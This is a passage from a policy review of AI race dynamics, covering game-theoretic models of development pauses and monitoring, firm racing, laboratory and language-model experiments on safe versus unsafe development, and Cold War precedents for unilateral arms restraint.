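Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a follower that breaks out later starts with more of it and reaches the frozen leader sooner, even though the capability gap has not changed. This shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
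| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window falls below 6.89 months, and monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth. From then on, each country would rather race than pay for monitoring. This shift would not be visible from the leader's lead alone.

The date depends heavily on the inputs.

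| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

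Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making a breakout more attractive. Monitoring at half the cost works until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a rival that broke out could catch up.

A follower six months behind but with the leader's compute could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries had equal capability as well as equal compute, any secret advance would put one of them ahead at once. Cooperation could then hold only if a breakout needed a long lead to be decisive. It could last until month 12.4 if 12 months of full-speed progress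 were decisive, but it could not start if six months were enough.

This complicates Roussel and colleagues' finding that two equal states in their model could keep a pause if they trusted each other. The countries in Gan's model are in a prisoner's dilemma, so trust doesn't help, and equality leaves less time to catch cheating.

Gan's choice of payoffs affects when cooperation can hold as much as the simulated dynamics do. The game assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, while the simulation puts it at 80 percent. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let a breakout succeed than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is credible from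 the start, but the benefit of avoiding a race is so small that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. This kind of agreement therefore requires governments to see a race as dangerous, but not so dangerous that none would rejoin one.

In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The clock applies if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it militarily. If only finishing first matters, this follower has little to gain by cheating, though a cheating leader would still be a problem.

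### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a way for the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit.

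A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but Plan A's compute grows more slowly after 2034, doubling every one to three years. By a rough calculation with Gan's other inputs unchanged, cooperation could last about three years if compute doubles every year and more than five if it doubles every three years. Gan's follower also breaks out with its whole research programme, whereas a cheater under Plan A might have only its hidden chips. If those were 1.5 percent of its compute, its own research would run at about 12 percent of normal speed and, by the simplified formula, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

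The plan also removes the leader's lead by making research public and letting China come close to American levels of compute. That leaves less time to respond if the agreement breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) warns that a country might break out using the large data centres the agreement had let it build. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and as little as a day in 2040. Gan assumes a smaller effect, with tenfold compute making research only about three times faster.

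To deter a breakout, the plan would have each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States broke out and China responded, both would lose their data centres. Chips in storage would survive, and the United States would have more of them, so China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would respond only if it feared loss of control enough to accept that drop.

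Forethought leans towards freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, a hardware freeze would stop catch-up time from shrinking, because it shrinks only when compute grows. But better algorithms can substitute for more chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A freeze on chips would therefore also require limits on research, which are harder to verify. Gan's pause begins at about the stage when a model can automate AI research. According to Barnett, once such a model exists, nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy, and it may run on only a few chips.

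### Racing firms and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) applies the same takeoff model to three firms in one country. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any firm ruins all three. A firm that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

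| | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to maximise joint payoffs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months is again an input, since Gan set the value of a head start so that racing firms would take that long. The simulation's result is that the same firms would take 69 months under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because a racing firm gains by overtaking its rivals, while a rule that slows all firms equally leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged. Each racing firm also takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

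One firm's restraint achieves much less than the common rule.

| Research share of the firm that holds back | Rivals' research share | Risk if one firm holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 61 percent, so most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained firm itself. By Gan's formulas, that firm's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. The firm would do better to speed up again. An accord that leaves speed to each company, like the one signed at the White House in September 2026, does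 not change this incentive.

A government could impose the common rule on its own firms, but the rule doesn't account for foreign rivals. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that a leader whose firms all spent 0.06 percent on research would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. Against a racing follower, the best common research share is 2.5 percent, which leaves a global risk of 57 percent. No government can impose a rule on two rival states, and coming second may hurt a state more than losing a commercial prize hurts a firm. The 69-month figure therefore shows how far competition can speed up development, not how slowly a state could safely go alone.

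### Where the calibration breaks down

The length of the takeoff has little effect on how long cooperation can hold. With a 36-month takeoff, it can hold until month 19.1 instead of 18.9, but the risk remaining after a 36-month mutual pause rises from 2.3 percent to 10.3 percent.

The model of firms is more sensitive. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, spending 50 percent on research is not an equilibrium, however much a head start is worth. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so firms have more reason to rush through it. A firm whose rivals spend 50 percent would then do better by either slowing almost to a stop or going as fast as it can.

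The calibration also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Firms would then spend more than half their compute on research even if speed did not help them win, because the danger would be too small to outweigh their impatience. At a risk of 25 percent the model still works, but a common rule reduces the risk by only 21 percentage points instead of 69. If speed did not affect who won the prize, firms would still close 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the main example. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which would fall in the range where the model fails. But those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier.

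## Laboratory experiments and evolutionary models

Most of the models above assume that players work out their best replies. Real people may instead copy what has worked for others, react to a rival's last move or misjudge the odds. Evolutionary models describe the copying, and experiments can test for all three.

### How unsafe development spreads

The main experiment on AI races is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, pairs of development teams, which could belong to firms or states, race over a fixed number of steps. A team that skips safety precautions avoids their cost and moves *s* times as fast. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first team to finish wins a much larger prize, which is shared if both finish together. A team that always skips precautions has a probability *q* of a disaster in which it loses everything it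 has gained. In the main version, the disaster does not hurt its rival.

Each team belongs to a population of 100 and follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. From time to time, a team compares its payoff with another team's. The better the other team is doing, the more likely the first is to adopt its strategy. Successful strategies therefore spread even though no team calculates which is best or needs to understand why they succeed.

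In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe teams racing each other split the prize, and so do two unsafe teams, but the unsafe teams get it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *q*. Mutual safety is therefore better when *q* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe development spreads only when *q* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because, in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe teams, unsafe teams win three times as much on average, before allowing for their speed and the risk of disaster. A safe team averages a quarter of a prize per race because it shares with safe rivals and loses to unsafe ones, while an unsafe team averages three quarters.

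If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. The types of game in the table follow from the same payoffs but are not in the paper.

| Chance of disaster | Game between two teams | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| 67% to 78% | Trust game | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Trust game | Safe development |

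Between 67 and 78 percent, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but imitation still leads the population away from it because a safe team does well only if most other teams are safe. Conditional safety does not help in a short race, because by the time a team copies its rival's unsafe move, the rival is ahead and will win the prize.

In a long race, the benefits of each step outweigh the prize, and safe and conditionally safe teams can come to dominate even when *q* is 60 percent. A race to superintelligence is probably closer to the short race, since the prize would be much larger than anything won on the way. Han and colleagues also find that safe development is harder to sustain when more than two teams race, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team.

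*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies which teams compete with each other. Unsafe development becomes much less common when a few teams have far more connections than the rest, but hardly changes when every team has the same number. This could matter in an industry with a few dominant firms, but it is less relevant to two states, which cannot learn what works by watching dozens of earlier races to superintelligence.

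### A race game with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model into a game for people to play. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 depending on the results.

Participants played in anonymous pairs, with each player acting as a company. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The players then saw each other's choices and progress. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and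 tied players split the prize.

Winners, but not losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

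If each player had to pick safe or unsafe development and keep to it, the expected payoffs in units would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Trust game |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Trust game |

Mutual unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 51.5 percent. Between about 51.5 and 92.1 percent, mutual safety is also an equilibrium, and above about 92.1 percent it is the only one. None of the three groups played a prisoner's dilemma, which requires a maximum risk between about 13 and 51.5 percent.

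The two trust games require very different amounts of trust. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, a player should develop safely only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too. When the maximum is 90 percent, they need to be only 3 percent sure. Yet from the second round on, people chose unsafe development about equally often in both games, 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. This comparison was Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered test, and they found no significant difference.

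In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64.0 percent. This was barely significantly higher than in the other two groups (*p* = 0.049 for each comparison) and far below the 100 percent that the equilibrium predicts. Participants' risk preferences, measured in a separate task by their choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played the race.

The benchmarks fit no better if players can respond to each other. Always developing safely is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe once, gain half a step and win with little risk. In equilibrium, players are unsafe almost throughout at 10 and 60 percent, and safe throughout at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results. In their best fit, a player who compares strategies with someone earning 50 units more switches to that person's strategy only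 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Because the two rates are so close, the model is weak evidence that people were moving towards an equilibrium.

### Reacting to a rival and falling behind

The rival's previous move best predicted a player's next move. Among players who were roughly level and had just developed safely, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just developed unsafely.

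The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of unsafe development by about a third, with a *p*-value of 0.048. This agrees with the formal models in which a follower has more reason to gamble than a leader. But the effect is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. In the same estimates, the effect is reversed for players who had just been unsafe, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. All of these analyses were exploratory, and the factors they include together explain only a small part of the variation in play.

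The experiment suggests that people respond to visible risk-taking by taking more risks themselves, and heads of state may do the same. But it is weaker evidence about heads of state because they face different stakes. A setback cost a winner a few pounds, and a player could avoid all danger by losing. A state that holds back is still in danger if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. People might be much more careful in a race that could kill them, or much more desperate if losing meant domination, and we can't tell which from a game with a £2 prize.

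### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The next table gives the results by maximum risk for five of the models, with ten races per model at each risk level. The first row shows what the evolutionary model predicts when successful strategies spread reliably.

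| Share of unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of these models follows the prediction closely. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, comes nearer. It made the unsafe choice almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. But two copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so unlike two governments, they can reach mutual safety without either having to trust a stranger.

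The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the instructions, and changing it from the most cautious version to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven, so the test doesn't show how well those seven understood the game.

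They also ran races with three to five players, which help explain why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when leading and 33 percent when last. With a bold executive, it was unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe development is faster, so players who favour it tend to end up in front. In the human data, the same problem could hide part of the effect of being behind. An experiment could avoid it by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

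### Does communication help?

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied communication in a simpler game about war. In each round, two players choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Four language models, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320.

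When the players did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in an attack. Letting them send public messages reduced this to 42.5 percent, and adding a third player raised it to 81.3 percent. When they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. Several models explained this by reasoning backwards from the last round, as in the theory of repeated games.

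The content of the messages can explain very little of the improvement. A player could read its rival's message only in the next round, but nearly all attacks came in the first (51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them). Some models must have held back because they knew they would be able to talk, or because the instructions mentioned it. If governments reacted the same way, a channel between them would be most useful when set up before a crisis. But the behaviour of language models is weak evidence of how governments would react, especially when the models differ so much. Across all four sets of rules, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 33 percent of Claude Sonnet's.

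### Exercises with advisers

Policy exercises come closer to showing how a government would argue about a race, because a head of state does not choose alone. *Intelligence Rising*, a board game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), typically has four teams, which represent governments and AI companies and play for four to five hours. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. A game like this can show how people respond to such a crisis but not how likely the crisis is, because its likelihood in the game depends on the judgement of the people who run it.

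*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise about AGI. Participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the group had to advise the president how to respond.

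Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Opinions also depended on whether arriving first would bring a lasting advantage, and participants wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. In terms of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, people advising the same government disagreed about both *K*, the gain from racing alone, and *c*, the harm from a race.

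Predd and colleagues do not say how many participants took each side, so we cannot tell from the exercise which view would usually win. The scenario also fixed beforehand that China would race, so participants could not find out whether American restraint would have changed its decision. The more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. In a real crisis, agencies and companies would have time to resist such a bypass, and the president might not follow the advice.

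## Earlier cases of unilateral arms restraint

States have sometimes given up weapons, or stopped testing them, without an agreement that bound their rivals to do the same. Five such cases help test the three ways one state's restraint can hold: restraint is the state's best reply whatever its rival does, the rival matches it, or the state's lead is large enough to allow it. Much of what happened can be explained by two Cold War ideas, a method for getting a rival to respond and an account of when a state can manage without a response.

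### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. He saw the arms race as a spiral of threats and counter-threats that one side could begin to reverse. As the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains, a state first announces a concession that is small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to show that its policy has changed. If the rival makes a comparable concession, the state makes a bigger one. If not, it can take the first one back with little loss. *Unilateral Initiatives* adds that the arms race also grew by unilateral steps rather than negotiation, as each side added weapons when it learned or suspected that the other had.

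A simple calculation, which is not Osgood's, shows why small steps help. Suppose a state gains 10 from full mutual restraint and loses 10 if it restrains itself fully and its rival does not. Stopping everything at once is then worthwhile only if the state thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Now suppose the state can instead go a tenth of the way, losing only 1 if its rival doesn't follow, and that a rival that matches this step will match all the others. The state then only has to put the chance of a match above one in 11. But that assumption could fail, because a rival could match the small steps and ignore the one that matters.

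President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and in June 1963 he announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union did the same, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty soon followed. The Belfer Center article also credits this approach with matching cuts in defence budgets, in troops in central Europe and in the production of material for nuclear weapons. Kennedy's concession was small in Osgood's sense, because both countries could still test underground and continued to do so.

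### Jervis on offence and defence

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma, and Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the fear of being exploited drives it more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can hold back, see what its rival does and respond later.

Whether a state is in that position depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. Defence has the advantage when protecting territory is easier than taking it, so that a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of its own. If the advantage is large enough, a state can be safe with much smaller forces than its rival and ignore much of what the rival builds.

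It also matters whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fortresses and fixed guns, for example, cannot be used to invade. If peaceful states can rely on such weapons, they can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive ones. Jervis combines the two conditions.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
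| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may find policies that are safe for both |
| Offence and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case, but only because its leaders wrongly expected attackers to win quickly. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. No state can protect its cities from nuclear weapons, but these weapons have an effect like that of a strong defence, because a state that could retaliate after any attack has little to fear from a rival that builds more.

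### Two moratoria on nuclear tests

In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own tests, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. The United States and Britain then stopped at the end of October, when talks on a test ban opened in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later. No treaty required any of them to stop. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first.

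This matched restraint lasted almost three years. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. Within two months it had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. Tests on that scale take a long time to prepare, and the United States could detect explosions much more easily than preparations. The United States resumed underground testing after two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. In Gan's model, a slow restart like this shortens the time a state has to respond to a breakout.

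The episode also made the next moratorium harder to believe. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in his memoirs that many officials under President Reagan remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again" (cited in Bidgood and Revill, 2026, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research).

Mikhail Gorbachev began the second moratorium in August 1985. The Soviet Union would stop testing until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and it lasted 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

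The United States was halfway through modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed, and some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through extra tests before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. If Reagan was right, Gorbachev had stopped testing while ahead and could wait for a while without falling behind. A Soviet paper from 1986 also noted that limits on testing could slow American work on space weapons.

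In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. This meant that it preferred mutual testing to a mutual halt, the preference that defines deadlock, so reassurance could not have led it to match Gorbachev's moratorium. It also did not help that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan one day before announcing the moratorium publicly, which Matlock described as typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Washington rushed out a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, and the Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction.

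The moratorium still seems to have had some effect. Bidgood and Revill think it helped revive talks on testing, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. The moratorium's effect is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's other efforts to end the Cold War.

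The United States did not match a Soviet test halt until seven years after Gorbachev's first attempt. Gorbachev declared another one-year halt in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin extended it. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, this prompted members of Congress to propose an American moratorium, which became law in October 1992. The United States has kept to it ever since. By 1992, the Cold War was over and both sides had finished modernising their forces.

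### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. The US Army had tested the weapons on land and at sea and believed it could carry out a large attack with them, but Nixon's scientific advisers reported that they were slow, unreliable in the field and hard to store. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great" because the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States kept its chemical weapons, which it considered more useful.

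Biological weapons were also cheap. The Central Intelligence Agency had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries would find few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical weapons. If such weapons spread, they would help weaker states more than the United States, so Washington supported a ban to deny others a way to threaten it.

The United States tried to make its restraint visible. From 1971 it destroyed its biological weapons stocks, converted its facilities, published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, with no provision for routine inspections.

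The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme into the largest in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Russian President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Bidgood and Revill cite a senior Russian scholar who said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States had done to prove them.

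Biological weapons are the clearest case of one state's restraint holding when its rival did not match it. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not restart its own programme, because biological weapons would have added little to its security. The Soviet Union could exploit American restraint, but the American nuclear arsenal limited what it could gain. Being exploited therefore did the United States little harm, which is a condition for restraint in Jervis's argument.

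### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush intended to do all this whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited it to take similar steps. About a week later Gorbachev announced comparable measures. Bush announced further measures on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin, who by then led Russia, responded with his own the next day.

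The immediate cause was a failed coup in Moscow in August, which made Bush fear for the control of Soviet nuclear weapons. A matching Soviet step would bring many of those weapons into central storage, where they would be safer. The American weapons had lost much of their value. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and some NATO allies wanted short-range weapons out of Europe. The Gulf War had also shown what precise conventional weapons could do. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, still thought that some of the nuclear weapons were essential for reassuring allies.

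Many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the offer was genuine. But the Soviet economy was failing, and one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, or some $260 million at the time. Officials also considered scrapping the whole bomber force to save money, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

Bush prepared the other side more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev, and Bush then telephoned him before speaking on television. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether this preparation made the difference, because the two leaders already trusted each other and the cuts were large. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood 2021) lists both Bush and Kennedy as presidents who used Osgood's approach. Bush did announce his concessions and invite matching ones, but his first step was sweeping rather than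 small.

No treaty has confirmed the cuts, and neither side could inspect the other's storage sites. American officials have since said Russia did not keep all its promises, but the United States did not respond by bringing back most of what it had given up.

### Anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Such a test, like Russia's in November 2021, leaves debris that can damage any satellite in its path, including those of the country that carried it out. The United States gave up very little. It had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with a missile, and the pledge let it keep the missiles and test them in ways that left no debris. Other countries could also easily detect a violation, because they can track debris.

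The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022, and more than 30 other states made the same pledge. In addition, 54 companies in 17 countries issued a joint statement of support. But Russia and China opposed the idea, and Sarah Erickson notes in an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill that none of the other major space powers has followed. In the same annex, Tong Zhao argues that Russia and China now resist a sensible proposal more if it comes from the United States than if it comes from a third country.

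### Did restraint last only where the weapon was worth little?

| Case | What the state gave up | Could its rival see this? | What the rival did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Nuclear tests, which both sides still wanted | Tests mostly, preparations hardly | Matched it, then broke out | Almost 3 years |
| American renunciation, 1969 | Biological weapons of low military value | Partly, through open conversion of sites | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Since 1969 |
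| Soviet moratorium, 1985 | Nuclear tests, after a busy series | Mostly | Went on testing | 19 months |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Short-range weapons of declining value | Partly, without inspections | Announced similar cuts in about a week | Largely since 1991 |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Tests that also endanger the tester | Yes | Opposed it | Since 2022 |

The table suggests that unilateral restraint lasts mainly where the weapon is worth little to the state that gives it up. The United States has kept to all three of its measures, but it gave up little in each case. Nuclear tests were worth more, and both moratoria ended when one side decided it needed to test. Even the American moratorium that began in 1992 came after more than 1,000 tests.

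A weapon's value to a state depends on what other weapons the state has. Biological weapons were worth little to the United States because it had nuclear ones, and short-range nuclear weapons were worth less after the Gulf War because conventional weapons had improved. A state without these alternatives might have valued the same weapons highly, so unilateral restraint is easiest for a state with another way to protect itself.

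A state can also give up little and get a large concession in response. In 1991 the United States gave up weapons that parts of its own armed forces no longer wanted, and the Soviet Union withdrew weapons that worried Washington a great deal. The 1969 renunciation led to a treaty banning biological weapons, though the Soviet Union, the most important other party, broke it. In both cases the Soviet Union had its own reasons to respond. It needed to save money in 1991, and by 1971 it was more interested in talks on nuclear weapons than in a dispute over biological ones. American restraint may have given it an occasion to act without changing what it wanted.

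Writers disagree about whether a state's first steps should be reversible. Osgood wanted them to be, so that a state could withdraw them if its rival did not respond. Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because a rival is more likely to believe them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, a firm that can never restart is easier to exploit. The historical cases do not settle the matter. American officials dismissed the 1985 moratorium partly because Gorbachev could easily reverse it, but the Soviet military seems to have doubted the American renunciation of biological weapons even after the United States had destroyed its stocks.

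Restraint on one activity may also leave the wider competition unchanged. India and Pakistan have each kept a moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty. Rabia Akhtar, also writing in the annex, notes that both have rapidly modernised their forces since then. A state that promised to stop training larger AI models might likewise keep its promise but continue racing by improving its algorithms.

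### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

None of the five measures required a state to give up a weapon it expected to be decisive. The United States faced a choice closer to that when it debated the hydrogen bomb. As Jervis recounts, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters believed catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. President Truman decided in 1950 to go ahead, and both countries had hydrogen bombs within a few years. Nobody can know whether American restraint would have been safe, but the decision suggests that a government is unlikely to hold back when it thinks coming second might be intolerable.

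Superintelligence might also fall into the most dangerous of Jervis's four categories. A system that can find weaknesses in a state's own defences can also find them in a rival's, so offence and defence would be hard to tell apart. If it could also disarm a nuclear power, offence would have the advantage. A state that held back would then lack the protection that made American restraint in 1969 so low-risk. If nuclear retaliation remained secure, the older cases would be a better guide. Mazarr, who expects slow and uneven progress, writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no sign that officials expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage soon.

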